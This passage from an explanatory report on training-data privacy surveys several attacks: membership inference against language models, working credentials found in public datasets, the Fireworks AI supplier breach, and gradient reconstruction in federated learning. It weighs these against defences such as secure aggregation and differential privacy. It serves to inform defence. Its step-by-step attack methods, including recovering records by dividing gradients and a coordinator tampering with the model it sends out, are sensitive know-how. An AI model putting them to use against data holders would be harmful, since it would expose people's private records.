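Researchers still use these test sets. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that analyses a model's attention patterns, the weights it gives to different words in a text. The attack requires a copy of the model. The paper reports an AUC of 0.996 on WikiMIA and says the attack identified 87.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Attention patterns may well contain traces of training, but this benchmark cannot distinguish those traces from signs of a text's age.

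Attacks work much less well when members and non-members are similar texts. Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words alone, and it did no better than chance. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, the comparison with the zlib compression program that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used on GPT-2 in 2020, beat or equalled every newer method. For data from the main pretraining stage, the best attack that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.61.

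When Shi and colleagues deliberately used mismatched texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes downwards. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the simple loss attack's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib attack's by 0.31. A flawed test set can therefore also make a working attack appear ineffective.

The exception was purpose-built sets of mathematics problems, on which the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Repetition does not seem to explain this, since some of these problems appeared only once or twice in training, while web pages that were much harder to detect appeared nine times.

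These attacks do without reference models. Training even one large language model takes a lot of compute, and LiRA needs many. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether the attacks are weak only because they lack reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each attack, as 256 were hardly any better. With one pass over a dataset of the usual size for the model, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the billion-parameter model it was 0.553. Hayes and colleagues drew members and non-members at random from the same web text, so the flaw described above does not apply, although Baidoo and Diboo classify this as a test set put together after training.

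Repeating training data made membership inference more successful. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset, then trained the same architecture for two passes over half of it, so that the total amount of training stayed the same. The attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between how vulnerable a text was to membership inference and how easily they could extract it, so a company that has tested for extraction still needs to test for membership inference.

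### One document or a whole collection

The most informative experiment so far gave the attacker a reference model that no real attacker could have. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the second, 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin to decide which document in each pair to include in the training data and which to leave out. The developer had already released a model from the same run without these documents, so the added documents were almost the only difference between the two models.

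The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document appeared once. In 85.4% of these pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner, but this effect was small compared with the variation between documents. With the near-identical model as a reference, the AUC was 0.767, and the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, 17% of the flagged documents would be members if 5% of the candidates were, and fewer than 1% would be if 0.2% were.

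When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but 5.5% of full scientific papers. The share of papers caught also rose with the number of copies, from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, although these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Post-training the model as an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

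A hospital or publisher that wants to know whether a developer used its whole archive can pool many weak signals from the collection, and this evidence adds up quickly. The table gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
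| Published checkpoint from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained by the same recipe, with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Without any reference model, the best AUC for one document was 0.566. A well-funded attacker could match the middle row if the developer publishes its training recipe and data, which few commercial developers do.

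Pairing members with similar non-members matters as much as the reference model. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of training also became more predictable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This shift (0.042 in the average log-probability per token) was larger than the effect of including a paper (0.023). Someone who tests a collection without comparing it to similar non-members could easily conclude that a developer had trained on it when the developer had only trained on similar texts.

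These experiments relied on published training data and access to token probabilities. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, attacked commercial models using only the text they returned. They report an average true positive rate of 42% at a false positive rate of 5% on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. This looks much stronger than the OLMo results, but none of the three developers publishes its training data, so outsiders can't confirm which texts were members. Even if the reported rates are accurate, only about 8% of the texts flagged as members would be members if 1% of the candidates were.

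### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Small datasets and repeated passes make fine-tuning data easier to memorise, and they also make membership inference easier. If the base model is public, the attacker can use it as a reference model instead of training one.

Using the base model as a reference has a drawback, because fine-tuning on loan files makes *all* loan files more predictable. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this effect in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned for three passes over 10,000 educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 for members and by 0.331 for similar texts left out of training. More than four-fifths of the improvement on members was therefore unrelated to membership. A few common technical terms also produced some very large drops, which can hide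 the small difference between members and non-members when losses are averaged.

Their attack counts votes instead of averaging:

1. Compute the loss of the base model and the fine-tuned model at every token of the record.
2. Slide a short window along the text, and add up each model's losses inside it.
3. Count a vote for membership whenever the fine-tuned model has the lower total.
4. Repeat with windows of different lengths and average the shares of votes.

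A technical term with a huge drop in loss can now affect only the few windows that contain it. Across eleven datasets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier method. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%. Even with this improvement, by the formula above, only about 13% of the examples it flagged would be members if 1% of all candidates were members. That share would rise to 94% if half of the candidates were members.

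The window attack needs the loss at each token, so the attacker must have the weights or an interface that returns the losses. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the model's answers. The researchers had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record, asked the target model those questions, and called the record a member if the model got at least two right. They fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, on half of each of four datasets and kept the other half as non-members. The average AUC was 0.873. On synthetic medical records the average was 0.815, which excludes GPT-4o because OpenAI's rules did not allow fine-tuning on such data. A defence based on differential privacy, which a later section explains, reduced the overall average to 0.708.

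The two AUCs are not directly comparable because the models and data differ, and this attack can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. If each question has four options, as in the paper's example, a model that guesses at random gets at least two of four questions right 26% of the time. If 1% of the records tested were members, fewer than 4% of those flagged by an attack with that false positive rate would be members, even if it caught every member. The attacker could require four correct answers, which random guessing produces only 0.4% of the time, but would then miss some members. A model may also know the answers from elsewhere, so the attack works best on facts that appear only in the record.

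A company that has kept some of its records out of training for comparison can run these attacks on its own model. Jebreel and Sánchez also suggest a warning sign that takes much less computation, the ratio of the model's average loss on held-out records to its average loss on training records. In their tests, LiRA attacks were more successful when this ratio was higher.

### Inferring other things about the training data

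In attribute inference, an attacker tries to fill in a missing part of a record. The attacker might know an applicant's name and employer and want the salary. One method is to try each plausible salary and pick the one that gives the strongest sign of membership. Luo and colleagues found that models rarely succeed at a closely related task, completing a phone number from the text before it. A correct guess does not prove a leak, because a model that has learned what surgeons usually earn can estimate a surgeon's salary whether or not that surgeon was in the data. To measure the leak, a researcher has to compare guesses about people in the dataset with guesses about similar people outside it.

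Property inference targets the dataset as a whole. A competitor might want to know what share of the bank's borrowers defaulted, which could be a business secret even if no individual is identifiable. The shift that Banaei and colleagues measured in unseen scientific papers is a clue to the make-up of the training data. Compared with the reference model, papers left out of training gained 0.042 per token, while unseen Stack Exchange posts gained 0.007. This is consistent with the inserted text, about 90% of which came from scientific papers. Among the smaller sources, the gains did not match the amount of text, so an attacker could not infer the proportions directly from the gains.

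In model inversion, an attacker searches for an input that the model scores highly for a chosen label. The attack is most worrying when a label stands for a single person. If a face recognition model has one label per person, the search may produce a picture that resembles the person whose label was chosen, though it need not match any photograph in the training data. If a label covers thousands of people, such as "will repay", the result is more likely to be a typical case than anyone's record.

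## How raw training data leaks from storage, suppliers and the training process

Someone who breaks into the storage that holds a dataset gets every record in full, and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Extraction and membership inference reveal only part of what a model trained on, and the attacker often can't be sure the result is right. There are usually several copies of a dataset, and a thief needs to reach only the least protected one. A bank's loan files, for example, might be stored in its own data warehouse, with a labelling contractor and on the machines of a company that fine-tunes models.

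### Working credentials in public datasets

Programmers often write passwords and access keys into their code, so training data that includes this code can give access to other systems. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, by Ayrey, describes a 2026 search for such secrets by Truffle Security, a company that makes a scanning tool. The company searched the public datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The tool tried each credential on the service that had issued it, so the total excludes expired keys and made-up examples.

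Fewer than 1% of the roughly 815,000 dataset repositories contained a working key, but the affected ones include some of the best-known pretraining datasets. The source code dataset The Stack and its copies held 51,571 working keys, and the Dolma family, published by the research institute AllenAI, held 28,110. About 145,000 repositories did not finish scanning cleanly, so the true total is probably higher. An earlier Truffle scan, covered in TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*, found nearly 12,000 secrets in about 400 terabytes of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The number of working keys found has therefore grown roughly in line with the amount of data searched.

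The potential harm from these credentials varies widely. Truffle found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the names suggested tutorials and hobby projects, and half of the MongoDB databases (the most common kind) held less than about 3 megabytes. The largest held 617.7 gigabytes. Another credential opened 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 300 million people, or around 3.7% of the world's population. That estimate calls for more caution than the count of keys because Ayrey has left its details to a later post.

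Crawlers copied most of the secrets from places where they had already leaked, such as code repositories and web pages. Less often, a dataset's publisher leaks its own key by uploading a notebook or backup that contains it. Of the Hugging Face access tokens that Truffle could trace, about 700 came from other people's material and 63 from the publisher's own.

More recently, secrets have leaked through published chatbot conversations. Someone pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's cloud access key into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats for research. Other users republished that collection, including the key, about 18 times. Truffle found another key, for the blockchain service Infura, in 1,131 datasets after a user pasted it once into ChatGPT and WildChat, another public collection, included the conversation.

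Deleting a secret from one dataset does little once others have copied it. Developers often filter, combine and republish datasets, and each new version includes the old secrets. About 44% of the working credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in ten or more. Everyone who downloaded the data also has a copy. Repetition adds to the risk because models memorise repeated text more readily, as the *Hubble* experiments showed.

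When a key leaks, the service that issued it can revoke it by no longer accepting it, which makes every copy harmless. This doesn't work for most personal data. A bank can cancel a card number, but it can't give a customer a new date of birth or medical history, so a leaked record stays sensitive wherever it has spread.

Hugging Face has built Truffle's scanner into its platform and emails publishers when it finds a working secret in something they upload. Many keys stay live anyway, which Ayrey attributes to people ignoring the warnings. Another reason is that the warnings often go to publishers who scraped someone else's key. These publishers can remove the key from the dataset, but only its owner or the issuing service can revoke it.

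Of the 787 working Hugging Face tokens in the scan, 237 gave write access to an account, so a thief could alter datasets as well as read them. Attackers also target dataset hosts directly, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which also involved stolen keys.

### The Fireworks AI breach

Companies that rent out machines for training and running models hold data from many customers at once. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, had two connected break-ins in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on October 6. In the second, on October 24, the attacker got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The stolen data included billing information, customers' access keys and datasets. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese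 news report on the company's bulletin, adds that it also included unfinished model weights for a few customers.

Fireworks blames the attack on a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. The attackers do not seem to have been after training data, but the stolen credentials also gave access to datasets, so a company may lose its training data to someone who had no particular interest in it.

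Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, lost data that was clearly meant for training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the company kept records of users' sessions with its coding agent in a cloud storage bucket and had given Fireworks a key to read them. Cursor had permission to train on these sessions. The attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied the data. A few sessions contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, which held more credentials. The attacker used one of these to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it.

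The original theft exposed sessions from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, the setting that keeps their code out of training. But it was serious because the training data contained live keys, the same problem that Truffle found on Hugging Face.

Uber lost far more personal data. The attacker took images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 149,346. Uber kept the data in a cloud environment it had built for Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that Uber's alerts did not go off because the attacker logged in with the supplier's valid credentials.

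Nothing public shows that anyone trained a model on the licences. A former driver suing Fireworks says he uploaded his licence to prove his identity when he signed up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). The complaint also alleges that the attacker reached information extracted from the images. A developer would need images paired with the text they contain to train a document reader, so data like this could easily become training data later.

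Transcripts of customers' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, an app for notes and documents, leaked after Notion sent them to Fireworks to be sorted into categories. The sorting was for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. The missing labels protect customers less if the text itself names people.

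| Stolen or exposed data | Why the company held it | Was it training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding sessions | Analysis and model training | Yes, in the sense that Cursor had collected it with permission to train on it |
| Uber's licence images | Identity checks, according to the driver's complaint | No evidence that it was |
| Notion's chat transcripts | Sorting chats into categories | No, customer data |
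| Messages from Chat & Ask AI | Chat history | No, user logs |

The last row comes from a separate case, described in Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). In February 2026 a security researcher reported accessing 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI through an exposed database. Some of the messages discussed suicide. Chat logs like these can also become training data, and the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M datasets consist entirely of chat logs.

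Early statements about what a breach exposed can be badly wrong. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, but a month later it confirmed that the attacker had reached some. Notion first heard that the stolen data was synthetic test data, then heard four days later that it might include real customers' chats. David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses, although each company traces its own loss to Fireworks.

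Labelling companies are another weak point because they work for many developers at once. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, one of the largest, had left thousands of pages of project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The documents were mostly instructions and details about contractors. Exposing them is less serious than losing a whole dataset, but labelling instructions affect what a model learns. In the Hugging Face scan, Truffle also found a company upload token in a dataset published by a labelling supplier.

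### What each protection would have stopped

*Collecting less* is the most reliable protection, since nobody can steal data that a company doesn't have. Cursor's users in Privacy Mode lost no coding sessions. The bank could leave names and account numbers out of the files it sends for fine-tuning, because they aren't needed to predict repayment. But a model that reads licences has to be trained on licences, and an unusual combination of job, town and salary can identify someone without a name.

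*Secret scanning* finds credentials in a dataset so that the owner can remove and revoke them. Thorough scanning could have stopped the attacker who stole Cursor's sessions from going any further, though it would not have prevented the theft itself. Cursor has since extended scanning to all its code and some other internal data. Scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix, and do not help find sensitive prose, such as a paragraph about someone's illness.

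*Encryption* at rest scrambles data on a disk so that someone who steals the disk can't read it, and encryption in transit scrambles data crossing a network so that an eavesdropper can't read it. Neither does much against stolen credentials, because a storage service normally decrypts files for anyone who logs in with permission to read them. The attackers at Uber and Cursor both had valid credentials, so ordinary encryption at rest would not have stopped them.

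*Access control* limits who can read or change data. Requiring a login, its most basic form, would have protected an openly exposed database. Cursor had given Fireworks read-only access, so the attacker could copy the sessions but could not use Fireworks's key to alter them. After the breach, Cursor also restricted many credentials to the networks where its suppliers should be using them, so a thief can't use them from elsewhere. That restriction fails if the attacker is already inside the supplier's network, as happened at Fireworks on October 24. A supplier's key should therefore give access to as little data as possible, for as short a time as possible.

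*Retention limits* reduce how much there is to steal. Most of the stolen Cursor sessions dated from 2025, so many were at least ten months old. 杨 reports that Fireworks keeps no data by default from its service for running models, and that as of its November bulletin there was no evidence that prompts or answers from that service had leaked. Datasets are harder to delete, because a developer may need them to retrain a model or investigate a fault. On November 4, Notion deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks, but the attacker had already taken the transcripts.

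Ordinary encryption leaves a gap during training, because the processor has to work on readable data. *Confidential computing* narrows this gap by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the processor, which even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. It usually works like this:

1. The bank encrypts its loan files and keeps the key.
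2. The supplier starts the training program in the protected environment.
3. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program, a step called attestation.
4. The bank's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the bank approved.
5. If they match, the server sends the key into the protected environment, which decrypts the files and trains on them.

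This protects the files from a dishonest administrator at the supplier and from an intruder who has taken over the rest of the machine. It can also help against stolen credentials. If only an approved program can obtain the decryption key, someone who logs in to the storage account gets encrypted files. That would have helped with data that only a program needed to read, which may include much of what companies send to suppliers like Fireworks.

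Confidential computing still depends on the hardware being secure and the approved program not leaking data. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors by tapping the connection to the memory chips. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attack needs physical access to the server, so a remote thief can't use it, though a dishonest data centre employee might. The approved program can also expose records by writing them to an ordinary log file, which confidential computing doesn't protect.

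### Federated learning

Another approach is never to gather the raw data in one place. In federated learning, the organisations that hold the data train a shared model together and exchange only changes to its parameters. Suppose three banks want a better loan model but may not show each other their customers' files. One round goes as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the current parameters θ to every bank.
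2. Each bank trains the model on its own files, for one step or for many.
3. Bank k sends back its update Δₖ, the amount by which each parameter changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to banks with more records, and adds the result to the parameters:

θ ← θ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of records at bank k and n is the total. The banks repeat this until the model stops improving. A thief who breaks into the coordinator finds parameters and updates but no loan files. Each bank still has to protect its own files, and the least secure of the three may be less secure than a well-run central store.

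### Reconstructing records from updates

An update can reveal the records behind it. The simplest case needs only division. Take a model whose first layer multiplies the inputs x by weights and adds a number called a bias, so that unit i in the layer computes zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradients for a single record are:

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) x  and  ∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives x, the complete record. Suppose an applicant earns 52 thousand a year, wants to borrow 10 thousand and has been in the job for 3 years. If the gradient for the bias is −0.4, the gradients for the three weights are −20.8, −4 and −1.2. Anyone who sees these four numbers can divide the last three by −0.4 to recover 52, 10 and 3.

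Training on several records at once, called a batch, mixes their values in the gradient. If a second applicant earns 30 thousand and contributes −0.1 to the gradient for the bias, division gives (0.4 × 52 + 0.1 × 30) / 0.5, or 47.6, which is neither person's salary. But a layer has many units, and each one mixes the records in different proportions, which helps an attacker separate them. If a unit responds to only one record in the batch, division recovers that record exactly.

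*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced a more general method for deeper networks. The attacker starts with a random input and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the real one. The attacker then adjusts the input to reduce the difference, much as training adjusts parameters to reduce the loss, until the two gradients match. The method recovered small images from batches of up to eight.

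Larger batches make it much harder to reconstruct images from participants' updates. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) recovered only a few recognisable pictures from a batch of 100 in *Inverting Gradients*. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the strongest attacks of the time assumed the attacker knew the correct labels and certain statistics about the batch. A real coordinator might have neither, and the attacks became considerably weaker without them. Participants also often train for many steps before sending an update, which mixes their records further.

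Text is less safe than images because a language model's vocabulary is finite, so an attacker can check each possible token against the gradient instead of searching through endless possible pixel values. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues used this to recover whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. The method works only if the batch contains fewer tokens than the number of values the model uses to represent each token. With 4,096 values, as in the smallest Llama 2 model, the limit would be about 40 messages of 100 tokens or two documents of 2,000. A bank would be exposed if it sent an update after every few customer emails, but much harder to attack this way if it trained on thousands of long files before sending anything.

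### Hiding each update in a sum

The coordinator needs only the total of the updates, so the participants can hide their individual contributions. This is called secure aggregation. Suppose that for one parameter the three banks, A, B and C, have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 15, A and C on 8, and B and C on 20:

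| Bank | Real update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 15 + 8 = 27 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 15 + 20 = 12 |
| C | 1 | 1 − 8 − 20 = −27 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The random numbers cancel in the total, so the coordinator gets the right sum without learning any bank's update. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks completely random.

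If bank C loses its connection before sending anything, the random numbers no longer cancel. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) solved this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* by having each participant split its secrets into pieces and distribute them among the others beforehand. If enough of the others combine their pieces, they can work out the missing numbers. The method adds fairly little overhead. With about 16,000 participants and 17 million parameters, each participant sends roughly twice as much data as it would without protection.

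Secure aggregation is weak in small groups. If B and C tell the coordinator their real updates, it can subtract 7 and 1 from the total and learn that A's update was 4. A coordinator that runs fake participants can do the same to a single real participant, so participants need a reliable way to know who else is taking part.

A dishonest coordinator can also tamper with the model it sends out. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues added a layer whose units switch on at slightly different thresholds of, for example, image brightness. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring units leaves only the records that fall between their thresholds, often just one. The attack recovered exact copies of records from large batches where earlier attacks had failed. It also threatens secure aggregation, because a sum of gradients from many participants is much like one gradient from a very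 large batch. Participants can protect themselves by agreeing on the model's design in advance and refusing to train any other, although a coordinator might still choose harmful parameter values within the approved design.

Companies that cannot legally pool their records can reasonably use federated learning with large batches, secure aggregation and a fixed model design, and they can add noise to the updates for differential privacy. Without that noise, the finished model can memorise a customer's record just as it would if trained on pooled records, and anyone who can query the model can try to extract it.

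## How to limit what a model retains about individuals

A company can limit what its model reveals about individuals in two ways. The first is differential privacy, which changes the training procedure so that no single record can affect the finished model by more than a set amount. This guarantee holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, but differential privacy is expensive, and developers often choose settings that make the guarantee weaker than it sounds. The second is to use cheaper measures, such as removing duplicates from the training data or filtering the model's answers, which make known attacks succeed less often but usually come with no guarantee.

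### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose the bank trains its model twice, once with an applicant's letter in the training data and once without it. If the two models are nearly the same, nobody can learn much about the letter by studying either of them. Training involves chance, so the definition compares how likely each result is in the two cases. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard form. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of results E:

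Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much adding one record can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1, adding a record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.7 times, and at ε = 8 it is about 3,000 times.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. It has to be very small, because a program that published each record in full with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. With a million customers, it would expose one on average. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a δ well below one divided by the number of individuals.

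The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, is the best-known model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count separately, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Removing one copy can change a probability by a factor of up to e², so removing all seven can change it by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. By this simple calculation, a text that appears seven times has almost no guaranteed protection, though a more careful calculation might give a lower figure.

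A person whose details appear in many documents has the same problem. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that protecting each user would be better wherever developers can tell which data belongs to whom. The bank can tell, so it should treat everything about one customer as a single record.

Two properties make the definition practical. The first, composition, means that the privacy losses from several computations on the same data add up to a total that the developer can track. The second, post-processing, means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by working with the result, unless they use the original data again. The bank could publish the model's weights, fine-tune the model on other data or let strangers query it, and the same ε would apply.

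### How DP-SGD works

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It follows the ordinary training cycle with a few changes:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record, instead of one for the whole batch.
3. Clip each gradient g by shrinking it if its length ‖g‖ is above a limit C.
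4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B and update the parameters as usual.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Clipping divides each gradient by max(1, ‖g‖/C), a rule that *LLM-CEG* (2026) applies to language models trained on patient records. With a limit of 1, it affects three gradients as follows:

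| Length of the gradient | Divide by | Length after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

Clipping changes a gradient's length but not its direction. If all three gradients pointed the same way, the third would make up 80% of the sum before clipping and 40% afterwards. More importantly, adding or removing any record now changes the sum by at most 1, however strange the record is. Random noise of about that size can hide the change. The complete update is:

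θ ← θ − η × [(1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + ξ],  ξ ~ N(0, (σC/B)²)

Here ξ is the noise in the average, and σ, the noise multiplier, sets its size relative to the clipping limit.

Private training needs very large batches mainly because of the noise. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was about 0.61, which across a billion parameters produces a noise vector about 19,000 times as long as the clipping limit. The sum of 1,000 clipped gradients can be at most 1,000 times as long as the limit, so the noise would be at least about 19 times as long as the sum. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences. Total noise also grows with the number of parameters, which fits Sinha and McKenna's advice to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without differential privacy.

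Adding up the ε of every step would give a total too large to be useful. An ε of 0.01 per step, for example, would add up to 1,000 over VaultGemma's 100,000 steps. Privacy accounting programs calculate a much lower total because they account for how unlikely a given sequence is to be in any one batch (about a 1 in 24,500 chance for VaultGemma) and how unlikely the noise is to help the attacker at every step.

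### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let E be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability of E when the record was in the training data is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the probability when it wasn't is its false positive rate (FPR). So:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Swapping the two datasets and applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ). The table shows the lower of the two limits, leaving out δ because it is tiny.

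| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 3.0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, ε = 8 allows an almost perfect attack. It still limits an attacker who can tolerate only one false alarm in 100,000, such as someone screening a whole city.

The same limit applies to how much an attacker can learn about one person. If the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone attended the clinic, a model trained with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 2.7%. With ε = 8, the maximum is 97%.

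These limits hold even if the attacker has the weights, knows every other record in the dataset and has seen the model at every stage of training. Real attackers usually have much less access and information, so actual leakage may be far below the limits.

### What audits find

An audit measures leakage by attacking the model and using the attack's success rate to calculate how large ε must be. Researchers plant an unusual record, called a canary, in the training data of some models but not others, and test how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. Ignoring δ, the first limit rearranges to ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR). For example, if an attack catches 30% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least 3.4. The true ε lies between this lower limit and the upper limit given by the mathematical analysis.

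Modi and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers with a canary and 200 without, all with ε = 10. Their audits found an ε between 0.47 and 3.46, depending on the dataset and the type of canary. This doesn't prove the models were safer than the guarantee implied, because stronger attacks in earlier studies they cite came within about 30% of the theoretical value, including some in which the attacker saw only the finished model.

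The number of models also limits what an audit can prove. Even if an attack made no mistakes on 200 models of each kind, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the standard calculation would prove an ε of only about 4.2. Proving an ε of 10 would take tens of thousands of models. Planting many canaries in a single training run takes less computation, but *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) warns that this can give looser bounds. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with ε = 5 found only about 0.09. That figure is a lower bound, so the model's real ε could be higher.

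Audits of fine-tuned language models matter most to the bank. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models of the same size on six datasets using four methods, then ran two membership inference attacks. The stronger attack used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on similar data, and the weaker one used the public base model. The table gives the average AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) as a range because Marek and colleagues averaged the results for datasets that resembled the pretraining data separately from the rest.

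| Privacy setting | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.97 |
| ε = 8 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.51–0.55 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.51 |

In practice, ε = 8 gave much more protection than its guarantee suggests, and almost stopped an attacker who had only the public base model. Marek and colleagues still consider the leakage at ε = 8 a real threat and recommend keeping ε below 0.1.

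However, their results at ε = 0.1 are hard to accept as they stand. Swapping a member for a non-member changes two records, which at ε = 0.1 can change any probability by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. If the researchers had picked the members at random, the expected AUC could not have been above about 0.55. Part of the measured 0.61 to 0.64 must therefore have another cause, such as a difference between the two groups of texts or a fault in the training code. For full fine-tuning on book text, the AUC even rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, when ε fell from 8 to 0.1. These problems weaken the case for using values as low as 0.1.

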